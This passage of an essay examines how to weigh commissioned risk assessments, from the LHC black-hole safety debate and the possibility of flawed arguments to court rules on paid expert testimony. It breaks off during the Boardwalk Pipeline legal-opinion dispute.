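Suppose a panel says the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the panel's argument contains a fatal flaw, and a one in 100 chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. The panel's figure adds almost nothing to this, so the reader's total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the risk the panel stated.

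More precise physics would not help this reader much, because cutting the panel's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would leave the total at about one in 100,000. Mangano said in a talk that if dangerous black holes were possible at the LHC, the chance of a particular white dwarf having survived was below 10⁻⁴⁰. That probability is calculated on the assumption that the model is right, so it does not measure the chance that the model is wrong.

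A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw does not mean a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. If the dam engineer's stability calculation contains a mistake, the dam may still stand for another hundred years. P(X|not A) is the risk of disaster when the reader can't rely on the argument and must judge from everything else they know.

Even careful scientific work can be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 per cent would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Errors in a scientific argument can come from the background theory, the model that applies it or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody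 in his day knew about radioactive heating. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American bomb designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

These rates are only rough guides to the reliability of a collider report. Ord and colleagues also cite a study that found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals. Most were slips in rounding or copying, and few rounding errors would overturn a conclusion about black holes. Johnson nonetheless treats the 11 per cent figure as a one in 10 chance that a paper is flawed, and suggests it as one measure of how likely CERN's assessment was to be wrong.

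The collider reports themselves are more relevant, and they contain several mistakes. In 1999 three CERN theorists concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. They had calculated that the risk was at most about two in a billion per year. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this limit was not reassuring for a run that long. At a yearly risk of two in a billion, the chance of catastrophe over 500 million years would be about 63 per cent. The Brookhaven panel had calculated a risk of up to one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions, and said this left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent wrote to its members, they revised the figure to one in 50,000 and stopped saying what level of risk was acceptable.

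Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a subtler flaw only after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such collisions are harmless, since nobody would be here to observe the outcome if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. So experts had overlooked serious mistakes in these arguments, which is evidence that P(not A) is not tiny. But none of the corrections revealed a likely catastrophe, which gives some reason to think that P(X|not A) is small.

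A conflict of interest affects this calculation mainly by raising P(not A), the probability that the argument is fatally flawed. Ord and colleagues note that people who want a particular answer, whether advocates or protesters, are liable to build a model that gives it. If commissioning the report from insiders makes a fatal flaw three times as likely, the risk in the example rises from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000. Nobody knows the right multiplier for particle physicists, and the evidence on the Gujarat auditors is a poor basis for estimating it.

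### Chains of assumptions and layers of argument

An argument often fails because it needs many things to be true at once. Suppose an assessor's conclusion depends on five independent assumptions, and the assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so the argument has almost a one in four chance of failing.

If the assumptions are not independent, the probability that they all hold is between 75 and 95 per cent. It is 75 per cent if no two assumptions ever fail together, because each then removes its own 5 per cent. It is 95 per cent if they all hold or all fail together, as they might if they all came from the same owner's file. Dependence can therefore raise the probability well above the result of simple multiplication, but can lower it only slightly.

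The analysis that put RHIC's risk below two in a billion per year needed about 30 steps, by Ord and colleagues' count. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated yearly risk. Even the chance of error in a single step would be far greater than that risk.

Alternative arguments for the same conclusion, by contrast, make it more secure. If three arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues admire this feature of Giddings and Mangano's work, in which a failure of the evaporation theory would not by itself expose anyone to danger. The benefit shrinks if the arguments share a premise, as it does when assessors all work from the same file. A reader of a safety report should therefore find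 out whether the conclusion needs all its premises or only one of several.

Other people can also make an argument more reliable by repeating its calculations independently. Ord and colleagues recommend a proposal from the physicist Francesco Calogero. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, another tries to show that the danger is real, and the two then criticise each other's work over several rounds. CERN's 2008 panel had no such opposing team, though Plaga did some of that work on his own.

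### Can the formula inflate any fear?

P(not A) and P(X|not A) are guesses, so a critic who picks large enough numbers can make anything look dangerous. This worry resembles "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which someone demands your money by threatening a disaster so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to assess catastrophic risks in public, discusses the objection that if tiny probabilities matter, a person who describes a large enough disaster might be able to prohibit almost anything.

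Ord and colleagues reply that the formula makes a large difference only when the stated risk is extremely low. If a report with a flaw puts a risk at 10 per cent, the true figure could be higher or lower, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any error will mean the true figure is higher. They also consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody can describe a mechanism, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two fears cancel. The fear of a black hole did not cancel in this way, because Giddings and other physicists who had no wish to stop the LHC had proposed how the collider might make one.

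But a mechanism does not by itself make the risk large. Someone could reason that the LHC could destroy the Earth only if hidden dimensions of the right size exist (say one chance in 100), Hawking radiation does not occur (one in 1,000), and the black hole grows quickly (one in 10). If these are independent, the risk without the white-dwarf argument is one in a million. With the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw in that argument, the total risk is two in a billion, only twice the stated figure. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example, but the two results differ by a factor of 5,000.

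The objection is right that the formula's output should not be treated as a measurement. But it does not justify the panel's estimate of one in a billion, which is right only if the panel's argument is certain to be sound. The disagreement in the collider case is mostly about P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what value to give it, and a separate argument that it is small could also be mistaken.

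Ord and colleagues still think the stakes make rough bounds useful. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the probability of catastrophe would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if there were only a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. That may well be true, but CERN would have to argue for it. They concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final word, but they did not say that the LHC was dangerous.

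*Big Bang, Low Bar* defends such rough figures on more practical grounds. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead can't avoid imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The same reasoning applies to the critics, since delaying an experiment has drawbacks and an argument for delay can be as flawed as an argument for safety.

### How the lawsuits ended

Opponents of the colliders sued in several countries, but by February 2010 no court had decided whether the safety case was right, according to Cartlidge. A Californian court dismissed a suit against RHIC because it had no jurisdiction over a laboratory in New York. Swiss judges dismissed a suit against CERN because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity. The European Court of Human Rights sent a short e-mail refusing to order a halt, without giving reasons. In Germany, opponents tried to make the government use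 its membership of CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. They lost, and by early 2009 had taken the suit to the Federal Constitutional Court.

The best-known case was filed in Hawaii by Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who had also sued over RHIC. They argued that the United States government had to prepare an environmental impact statement because it had helped pay for the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in 2008, ruling that American funding and participation did not give her court jurisdiction under the environmental law. According to Johnson, she wrote that the dispute reflected "disagreement among scientists" and concerned more people than just physicists, but suggested that it should be settled through politics.

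These dismissals are not evidence that the LHC was safe, because a judge without jurisdiction would dismiss the case even if the machine were dangerous. They do show that a commissioned report on an extreme risk may never be tested by cross-examination, even when members of the public go to court over that risk.

### Why Johnson thinks the ordinary rules fail

Johnson considered what would happen if a case got past these obstacles. The opponents would seek a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an activity until the court holds a full trial. Under one common American test, they must raise serious questions and show that the hardship of refusing the order sharply outweighs the hardship of granting it. An injunction would idle thousands of people and delay great discoveries, but losing the Earth would be far worse. The balance of hardship therefore favours the opponents however weak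 their physics is.

The judge would then have to decide whether their questions were serious, perhaps at a hearing ten days after CERN learned of the case. John Ellis, a CERN theorist on the 2008 panel, seemed to think that the paper by Giddings and Mangano might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Johnson found a 1946 case in which a federal appeals court blocked coal mining that might have caused a landslide onto a railway, saying it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson admits that if judges applied that sentence literally to every alleged catastrophe, frivolous objectors could halt any project too complicated for a judge to follow. But nobody could challenge a laboratory's view of its own safety if judges always deferred to the scientists.

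Comparing costs and benefits gives the judge little more help. The American judge Richard Posner estimated that RHIC would cost society $100 million more than it was worth, after allowing for a one in ten million yearly chance of human extinction. Johnson raised the assumed research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million and cut the assumed value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000. With those changes, the estimate became a net gain of $1.1 billion. Posner had said that he plucked the research figure out of the air, so a judge has little reason to rely on either result.

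American courts also screen expert evidence for reliability, partly by asking whether the expert's theory is testable, peer reviewed and generally accepted. Johnson argues that none of these criteria helps. The direct test of the danger is to run the machine, and years of safe operation would prove little if a black hole grows slowly. Ellis told colleagues in August 2008 that they would know within weeks that his panel was right, but that does not follow from Giddings and Mangano's calculations. General acceptance is also hard to interpret when CERN itself says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research.

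Johnson's point about testing is less convincing for the white dwarfs, because a court could ask an astronomer with no connection to CERN to measure them again. His point about general acceptance is more convincing, because agreement among physicists is much weaker evidence if most of them relied on the same paper or had reasons to stay quiet.

### Judging the scientists instead of the science

Johnson proposes that judges examine the circumstances in which scientists reached their conclusion. Judges would ask how new the theory is and how many assumptions and calculations the argument needs. They would also ask whether group loyalty or wishful thinking could have misled honest scientists, and whether anyone's career or ambition depended on the answer. They can investigate this by questioning witnesses and ordering organisations to hand over documents. Johnson cites the investigators of the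 *Columbia* space shuttle disaster, who blamed NASA's organisational culture as much as the piece of foam that pierced the heat shield.

Johnson finds several warning signs at CERN. Its physicists had changed their argument twice, and many of them had spent much of their careers on the LHC. They also remembered that the United States Congress had cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993 after spending $2 billion on it. Some physicists blamed the cancellation partly on divisions among physicists, which gave them a reason unrelated to black holes to present a united front. When Calogero criticised the safety work on RHIC, he thanked several colleagues without naming them, so that they would not be associated with his views. Johnson calls his preliminary assessment unpromising for CERN, but says he is agnostic about whether a court should have stopped the LHC.

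In his 2017 chapter, Johnson adds that judges could compare what experts say about their own project with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall, for example, dismissed the danger from the LHC as negligible, but when writing about the financial crisis she warned that experts have conflicts of interest and overlook unlikely events. It is fair to ask a witness about such a difference, but it proves little, because an expert may have better reasons for confidence in physics than in banking. Randall acknowledged the tension and said she did not quite know how to resolve it.

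The physicists rejected most of this. CERN's spokesman, James Gillies, told Cartlidge that the 2008 study had been peer reviewed and that the scientists on the policy committee came from outside CERN. Ellis said that Johnson's article read like a prosecution speech and that a court would have to ask whether the science was right. Don Lincoln, a physicist at the American laboratory Fermilab, did not want a project's fate to depend on "a silver tongue instead of a scientific fact", and feared that an adversarial trial would give unsupported arguments too much weight.

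Ellis also said that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion", although the community was entitled to see CERN demonstrate the arguments. Johnson takes this as a sign that the research set out to reach a particular result. Ellis may have meant only that the evidence from cosmic rays was overwhelming. On either reading, the panel's verdict carries very little weight of its own, like that of an engineer who passes every dam, so readers have to judge the published reasons instead.

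The physicists are right that evidence about motives cannot settle a question about black holes. Such evidence is also less informative than Johnson suggests, because nearly every large laboratory has loyal staff and money already spent. Suppose these features lie behind 95 per cent of unsound safety arguments and 90 per cent of sound ones. Finding them at CERN should then barely change a judge's mind. She would learn much more from something specific, such as a calculation that the panel left out or a member whose doubts never reached the published version. Only the laboratory may know about such things, but a court could demand the documents, whereas no court order could establish a physical premise such as the number of dimensions in the universe.

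Kent told Cartlidge that he would prefer independent experts to assess an experiment before anyone builds it, and the experiment to go ahead only if the risk is below an acceptable level. In 2008 an unfavourable report would have idled the LHC, which had cost €6.3 billion, so an earlier assessment would have put less pressure on the assessors. But CERN had decided to build the LHC in 1991, ten years before theorists suggested that it might make black holes. Even fully independent assessors in 1991 could have missed the danger that people later argued about.

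## When do courts exclude or discount a commissioned expert opinion?

The suits over the particle colliders ended before any judge had weighed the physicists' reports, but judges routinely rule on paid expert opinions in more ordinary disputes. They assess an expert's interest in the outcome separately from the premises of her opinion, and American judges are much stricter about the premises.

### Payment does not disqualify an expert

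In American federal courts, an expert's lack of independence affects the weight of her evidence but not its admissibility. A party can even testify as an expert in its own case, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's comparison of several countries' rules in *WBLI v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015). If residents sued a dam owner who was an engineer, he could testify as an expert that his dam was safe, and their lawyer would have to persuade the jurors to discount his opinion.

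Independence can still matter indirectly, because the judge must decide whether an expert's methods are reliable enough for the jury to hear her. The best-known discussion comes from a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Two children born with incompletely developed limbs sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The courts at first rejected the children's experts, largely because the experts' opinions ran against the scientific consensus. General acceptance among scientists was then the usual test, although judges sometimes took the expert's own word for it, as the National Research Council's *The Supreme Court Trilogy* points out. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told judges to look more broadly at whether the reasoning was scientifically valid. They could consider testing, peer review and how often the technique goes wrong. The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal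 appeals court for the western states.

Judge Alex Kozinski wrote the new decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), which appears in the Environmental Law Reporter. He wrote that payment does not necessarily cast doubt on an expert, since few experts testify for free. But he thought it very significant whether the testimony grew out of research the expert had done independently of the litigation. An expert whose findings were on record before anyone hired her is less able to tailor them to a client. Independent research also usually has to meet some standard to attract funding. And because few scientists are likely to be studying the exact question in dispute, a party looking for a favorable opinion has fewer experts to choose from.

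None of the children's experts had studied the drug's effect on limbs before the lawyers hired them, but Kozinski did not reject their testimony for that reason alone. An expert without independent research could rely on publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Failing that, she could explain exactly how she reached her conclusion and support her method with an outside source, such as a textbook, because her own assurance was not enough. The source only had to show that a recognised minority of scientists used the method.

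This test doesn't suit the dam engineer well, because nearly every report on a private dam is commissioned. Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint and DNA analysis, which largely serve the courts, and an owner's lawyer could argue that dam inspection deserves one too. The test is more useful when applied to separate parts of the report. If the engineer published her estimate of the local earthquake risk years before she met the owner, she can't have adjusted it for this client, though the owner may have hired her because of it.

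The independence test also played a smaller part in the Bendectin case than its fame suggests. It helped to exclude only one expert, who claimed to know that the drug had caused these children's injuries but could not explain how he had ruled out other causes. Kozinski said he would have been inclined to let the children's lawyers try again to show that the other experts' methods were sound. The children lost because none of those experts would say that the drug more than doubled the risk, which California law in effect required.

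### Why the Supreme Court set aside Exxon's research

In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave no weight to research because of its funding. The Court was reviewing $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and one of its concerns was that juries award such damages unpredictably. Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and others had studied this by giving the same hypothetical case to many mock jurors. Justice David Souter listed four of these works in footnote 17 and wrote that because Exxon had funded the research in part, "we decline to rely on it", according to the text in Litigation and Trial's *SCOTUS Brings the Hammer Down on Sunstein for Selling Out* (2008).

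Souter pointed to no error in the studies and no sign that Exxon had influenced them. In effect, the Court gave them no weight, as if the researchers were equally likely to report these results whether or not they were true. That is harder to defend than discounting them. The footnote shows that judges can ignore funded research when they write an opinion, but it includes no test for when they should. It is also not a rule about admissibility, because nobody was proposing to put these studies before a jury.

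Lee Epstein and Clarke (2010), in *Academic Integrity and Legal Scholarship in the Wake of Exxon Shipping*, argue that courts should not judge academic work solely by who funded it. They want judges to apply scientists' existing standards of reliability, validity and transparency. These standards work well for a mock-jury study, which another team can repeat with new jurors, but they help less with a dam report if only the owner has the decisive facts. The law firm Horvitz & Levy quoted a scholar who thought highly of the mock-jury research and found the *Exxon Shipping* footnote troubling, because on some questions no other studies may exist.

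*Footnote 17 in Exxon Decision Gets Dissed and Dissected*, in the ABA Journal, reports that some critics also said Souter had disclaimed the studies but adopted their approach. If they are right, the funded work still influenced the decision, and the footnote made that influence harder to see. When a judge openly discounts such work and explains by how much, the losing side can at least respond to that reasoning.

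### When partiality can exclude an expert

Canadian judges can exclude an expert's evidence for partiality, though they rarely should. In the case that established this, shareholders sued their company's former auditors for negligence after another accounting firm reviewed the books and found what the shareholders took to be mistakes. They then hired a forensic accountant from a different office of that firm to give an expert opinion. The auditors objected that she was not impartial, and the first judge struck out her evidence. Nova Scotia's Court of Appeal restored it, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that decision because it found no evidence that she was unable or unwilling to be fair.

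Under the court's test, an expert owes the judge fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and this duty overrides anything she owes the client. Someone who can't or won't fulfil it does not qualify as an expert. A signed statement that she accepts the duty is usually enough to meet this requirement. If the other side then shows a realistic concern that she will not comply, the party calling her must prove on the balance of probabilities that she can and will. Even if she qualifies, the judge may exclude her evidence for doing the trial more harm than good, and will consider any remaining doubts about her impartiality in making that decision.

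Justice Thomas Cromwell, who wrote the judgment, expected judges to exclude experts at the first stage only in "very clear cases". A fee from one side is not enough to exclude an expert, and in most cases neither is a job with that side. He was more concerned about experts with a direct financial interest in the result, a very close family tie to a party, or a risk of professional liability if the court rejects their opinion. He listed experts whom courts had excluded earlier, including one who stood to lose 40 per cent of his pay if his side lost and another who was the defence lawyer's father.

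An engineer who inspects the dam for a flat fee would pass this test easily. She might not if the owner had promised her a bonus for a favourable verdict, or if she had certified the same dam five years earlier, because finding that it was already unsafe then might expose her to a lawsuit. The American dam rules avoid the second problem by forbidding consultants to review their own earlier work.

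Cromwell's "acid test" was whether the expert would have given the same opinion no matter which side had hired her. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues effectively ran this test on a group of forensic experts, whose scores on the more subjective instrument did change with the side. A judge can't run the test on one person, so he or she has to rely on the expert's signed statement, but in Short's small experiment, reminding experts of their duties made no measurable difference.

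The acid test detects pressure on an expert, but not whether the client chose her for views she already held. An engineer whom the owner picked for her optimism about earthquakes would pass, because she would give the residents the same low earthquake rate if they had hired her.

Another Canadian rule, in Nova Scotia, does more about that. It requires an expert's report to include everything the expert regards as relevant and to draw attention to anything that could reasonably lead to a different conclusion. The owner could still choose an optimistic engineer, but an engineer who followed the rule would have to tell the court that other specialists put the earthquake rate a hundred times higher.

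According to the Supreme Court of Canada, English courts treat an expert's interest in the outcome much as Canadian courts do. Lord Phillips, a senior English judge, wrote in 2002 that it is always desirable for an expert to have no actual or apparent interest in the outcome, but that an interest does not automatically disqualify her. English judges do, however, exclude experts who are unwilling or unable to carry out their duty to the court. In Australia and the United States, an expert's partiality generally affects only the weight of the evidence. The practical difference between these countries is small, because even in Canada most experts with an interest can testify.

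### When the facts do not support the opinion

American judges have more power over an expert's premises. Since 2000, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable principles and methods, reliably applied to the case. Many courts nonetheless let juries decide whether an expert's factual basis was sufficient, and the committee that drafted a December 2023 amendment said that these courts had applied the rule incorrectly. The amendment made clear that the party offering the expert must show that her evidence is admissible, and that her opinion may not go further than her basis and method reliably support.

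The Supreme Court had already held in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is too wide an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. A judge does not have to admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (Latin for "he himself said it"). Suppose the engineer drills cores from the left end of the dam and concludes that the right end is sound. Her measurements are correct and her method is standard, but she has given no reason to think the two ends are alike. Construction records showing that both ends came from the same batch of concrete might close the gap.

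The most instructive recent case is *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (judgment and both dissents on FindLaw). In 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, considered whether a damages expert should have been allowed to testify. A jury had found that Google's Nest thermostats infringed EcoFactor's patent and awarded EcoFactor about $20 million. EcoFactor's expert, David Kennedy, had told the jury that three other companies agreed to pay EcoFactor a certain rate per thermostat, redacted as "$X" in the published judgment, and concluded that Google should pay the same.

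Kennedy's opinion failed on its premise that the three companies had agreed to this rate. Each had paid a lump sum. Their contracts recorded EcoFactor's belief that $X per unit was a reasonable royalty, but not the companies' agreement to it. Two of the contracts included an explicit statement that the sum was not based on sales and did not reflect a royalty.

Kennedy's only other support was EcoFactor's chief executive, who testified that each lump sum came from multiplying $X by the licensee's past and projected sales. But he had never seen the licensees' sales figures. Nobody could check his claim without them, since a $1 million payment could reflect a rate of $1 on a million thermostats or $2 on half a million. The majority called his testimony "an unsupported assertion from an interested party" and held that Kennedy could not base an opinion on it. It ruled that the trial judge should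 have kept that opinion from the jury, threw out the award and ordered a new trial on damages.

Kennedy's fee played no part in this reasoning. His client's interest counted against him because he had taken the decisive fact on the client's word. An American court may therefore exclude an expert for accepting what the owner told her, even though it would never exclude her for being paid by the owner.

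Judge Jimmie Reyna objected that the chief executive was an ordinary witness to his own company's deals, and that Google had not challenged him as one. The jury had also heard about the rate from the chief executive, so excluding Kennedy might have changed nothing. Judge Leonard Stark thought the evidence pointed both ways and that it was the jury's job to choose between versions of the facts. The committee behind the 2023 amendment had taken the same view of experts who rely on contested facts.

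The majority's argument is strong for the two contracts that denied any link to a royalty. It is weaker for the third, with Johnson Controls, which contained no such denial. Johnson Controls had written in an email during the negotiations that it was "applying the rates". The majority answered that Kennedy had not relied on that email, and that a court must judge an expert by the evidence the expert used, not by everything in the record. This means a dam owner can't later defend an engineer's report with documents the engineer never considered.

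The reach of the decision is uncertain. Stark read it as covering only testimony that is undoubtedly contrary to a critical fact, which would make it irrelevant to most cases. The majority stressed that the premise concerned a concrete fact about the past, not a matter of unavoidable imprecision on which experts may legitimately differ. It also noted that Kennedy had vouched for the premise as an expert rather than merely assuming it for his calculation. An engineer who writes "I assume the file is complete" therefore seems less likely to have the opinion excluded than one who writes "the file is complete", but the owner would then need other evidence that the file is complete.

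### When nobody challenges the report

In England, a party who does not challenge an expert's premises at trial may have to accept them. In the UK Supreme Court case *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), a man who had fallen seriously ill on a package holiday in Turkey sued the travel company. He relied on a report by the microbiologist Hugh Pennington on the cause of his illness. TUI did not cross-examine Pennington and criticized the report only in its closing submissions. The trial judge found the report inadequate and dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal agreed that a court need not automatically accept an expert's report.

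The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. A party who wants the judge to reject a witness's evidence must normally challenge it in cross-examination, under a rule dating from the 1893 case *Browne v Dunn*. The rule protects the witness as well as the parties, according to CMS's *Supreme Court clarifies position on uncontroverted evidence*, and it applies to every kind of witness. The claimant still has to prove his case, but Legal Futures' *Supreme Court* (2023) reports that it was "not fair" of TUI to save its criticisms for the end, when Pennington could no longer answer them.

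The judges allowed exceptions, and Falcon Chambers' *Case Note re Tui v Griffiths 2023 UKSC 48* counts seven. A judge may reject an unchallenged opinion if it is a bare assertion, contains an obvious mistake, or has a factual basis that turns out to be wrong. Lord Hodge, who wrote the judgment, distinguished a bare assertion from a report with inadequate reasoning. Pennington had given reasons, even if they were open to question. Doughty Street Chambers' *TUI and the 7 exceptions* adds that his report did not depend on a misunderstanding of the facts or on unrealistic assumptions. The decision is therefore a poor guide to judging a report that depends on either.

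The British rule against bare assertion resembles the American one in *Joiner*, but *Griffiths* limits how a judge can use it. If the dam engineer gives even one thin paragraph of reasons for her earthquake rate, a judge who finds them unconvincing may still be unable to reject the rate unless the residents' lawyer questions her about it. The lawyer can do that without a rival expert, but he has to know that the rate is the weak point, and residents who can't afford their own engineer may not find out in time.

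### The dam report in court

Suppose the residents sue in an American federal court and the owner offers the engineer's report. She took the concrete's strength from the construction records and never tested it. Engineers often work from records, so if nothing contradicts the records, a judge would probably admit her opinion and leave the residents to cross-examine her. If the residents get permission to drill cores from the concrete and the cores turn out weak, the two sides' experts will be relying on conflicting facts, and the jury will normally decide between them.

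Courts are more likely to exclude an expert's opinion if the file she relied on contradicts it. The reviewers at Oroville Dam judged the rock under the spillway to be non-erodible, although old drilling logs showed otherwise. If they had repeated that judgement in court, opposing lawyers could have objected much as Google did to Kennedy, but they would first have had to find the logs, which the reviewers had not done.

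The engineer has only the owner's word that the file is complete. *EcoFactor* is most useful here because the owner's assurance also comes from an interested party. If the engineer vouches for that assurance, the residents can ask the judge to exclude whatever depends on it. The owner could respond by calling the person who kept the files to testify from personal knowledge about what was and wasn't put in them. Reyna's dissent suggests that this would often be enough for a jury to hear the engineer's opinion. That witness would be better placed than EcoFactor's chief executive, who testified about figures he had never seen.

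A court order to open the files may bring the old memo about a void under the dam to light. Without one, or if the memo has gone missing, the engineer's opinion may well reach the jury with the gap still in it. (Whether the owner's written assurances would count as hearsay is a separate problem.)

These rules do least to check the earthquake rate. No existing record can contradict the engineer's figure as the contracts contradicted Kennedy's. If she took it from a published study, she has the kind of outside source that Kozinski asked for, even if most specialists prefer a higher figure. She would fail only if she gave no source or reasoning, or if her rate came from a region with quite different geology and she could not explain why it applied. An owner who can afford a competent engineer should easily avoid both mistakes.

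### When neither side can test the premise

In a well-funded lawsuit, the residents would hire their own expert. Suppose the owner's engineer puts the yearly chance of a destructive earthquake at one in 100,000, and the residents' engineer puts it at one in 1,000. Over 50 years, the chance would be about 0.05 per cent by the first estimate and about 5 per cent by the second. If both engineers have published support and explain their reasoning, the judge should admit both. A judge who insisted on a tested theory would have to exclude both, and the residents, who have the burden of proof, would then lose for lack of evidence. Strictness about untestable premises therefore favours the side without the burden of proof, even though it appears neutral.

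Some of the Supreme Court's criteria also become hard to apply when all the testing comes from the parties. In a footnote to his Environmental Law Reporter opinion, Kozinski asked, without answering, what judges should infer if only a party's own experts have tested a method, and how they should decide what error rate is acceptable. Nobody has an error rate for predictions of an earthquake that may come once in 100,000 years.

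If both engineers testify, the jurors must choose between them or find some way to combine their figures, and these rules don't specify which. Suppose the jurors think there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner's engineer is right and a 40 per cent chance that the residents' engineer is. Adopting the more believable figure gives a yearly risk of one in 100,000, while weighting the two figures by their chances of being right gives about one in 2,500, which is 40 times as high. A lawyer might say that the residents have failed to prove the higher rate, but an engineer deciding whether to lower the reservoir would be foolish to ignore a 40 per cent chance that it is correct.

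In the Bendectin case, Kozinski could at least turn the legal standard into a number. About one child in 1,000 has this kind of limb defect even without exposure to the drug. If a drug multiplies the risk by R, it causes a share (R − 1)/R of the cases among exposed children, which exceeds one half only if R is more than 2. If the rate among exposed children were 1.8 per 1,000, the drug would have caused 44 per cent of their cases, and every family without other evidence would lose. Kozinski acknowledged that this was unjust to some families, but a lower threshold would make the manufacturer pay for many defects it had not caused.

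No such conversion is available for the dam. The Bendectin families had to prove what had probably caused a past injury, and "probably" means more than 50 per cent. The residents want to prevent a disaster that even their own expert thinks is unlikely to happen in their lifetimes. Rule 702, *Joiner* and the tests for partiality cover who may give an opinion and on what basis, so courts can't use them to decide whether a 5 per cent chance of disaster over 50 years is an acceptable risk.

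A premise can also go unexamined because both sides share it. If the two engineers rely on the same catalogue of past earthquakes, neither has a reason to attack it, and the lawyers may not realise that it could be incomplete. American judges can appoint their own expert, who might notice the problem.

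## When may someone rely on an opinion they paid for?

A court mainly asks whether an expert's opinion is right, but the client who followed it may care more about whether he is protected if it is wrong. Suppose a regulator finds that a dam is unsafe and wants to fine the owner, who answers that his engineer had approved it. A reliance defence, if he has one, may spare him the fine because he followed professional advice in good faith, even though the advice was mistaken. The defence does not make the people who live below the dam any safer.

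An honest dam owner can reasonably rely on a safety report he paid for, whether or not it turns out to be right. If he told his engineer what to write, he can't claim to have relied on her, even if the dam turns out to be sound.

Under American tax law, a company that pays too little tax because of bad advice still owes the tax, but it may avoid a penalty if it relied in good faith on a competent adviser and gave that adviser accurate information. Under the Treasury's penalty regulations, it loses this protection if the advice depended on unreasonable assumptions, including ones about future events, or relied unreasonably on the company's own statements. This gives clients a reason to check the assumptions as carefully as the conclusion.

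Delaware courts gave the two questions different answers in a dispute they have spent more than seven years on. The dispute concerns a legal opinion that the conglomerate Loews needed before it could buy out the other investors in its pipeline company, Boardwalk.

### What the lawyers had to conclude

*Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP* (Traynor, 2025), the majority judgment of the Delaware Supreme Court, describes how the opinion came to matter. In 2005 Loews put its three natural gas pipelines into Boardwalk, a limited partnership, and took it public. Loews kept control through the general partner, the entity that runs a limited partnership. The partnership was attractive because of a new policy at FERC, which regulates gas pipelines as well as dams. FERC sets a pipeline's maximum rate, called the recourse rate, based on the cost of providing its service. It had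 begun to let partnerships count income tax as a cost for all their partners, whether or not each partner paid tax at the corporate level.

Loews worried that FERC might reverse this policy, so the partnership agreement gave the general partner a right to buy all the publicly held units at their average price over roughly the previous 180 trading days. To use this right, the general partner needed a lawyer's written opinion that Boardwalk's tax status had, or was reasonably likely to have, a "material adverse effect" on the maximum rate Boardwalk could charge customers. The opinion also had to be acceptable to the general partner. The public investors had no part in choosing the lawyer or preparing the opinion, although the opinion was one of their few protections against a buyout at a time that suited Loews.

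Michael Rosenwasser led the legal team that drafted this clause. He testified that the words "material adverse effect" were there to stop an insubstantial change from triggering the buyout, according to a later judgment by the trial judge in the case (Laster, 2024, *Bandera Master Fund LP v. Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, LP*).

### The tax question FERC had not answered

In March 2018 FERC proposed to stop partnerships from claiming the tax allowance. The proposal did not change any of Boardwalk's rates, and Laster lists four things that still had to happen before it could. FERC had to adopt the policy unchanged and rule against the pipelines on a related question about deferred taxes. Someone then had to bring a rate case, the formal proceeding in which FERC resets a pipeline's maximum rates, and Boardwalk had to lose it by a material amount.

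The deferred taxes were the hardest part to predict. American tax law lets a pipeline company write off its equipment faster than FERC's calculations assume, so the company pays less tax than FERC expects in the early years and more later on. The postponed tax builds up as a balance in its accounts. Because this balance works like an interest-free loan from the government, FERC used to subtract it from the investment on which the company could earn a return. In March 2018 FERC asked for comments on what should happen to these balances if the tax allowance disappeared. Pipeline companies wanted to eliminate them, which would support higher rates, and their customers wanted the opposite.

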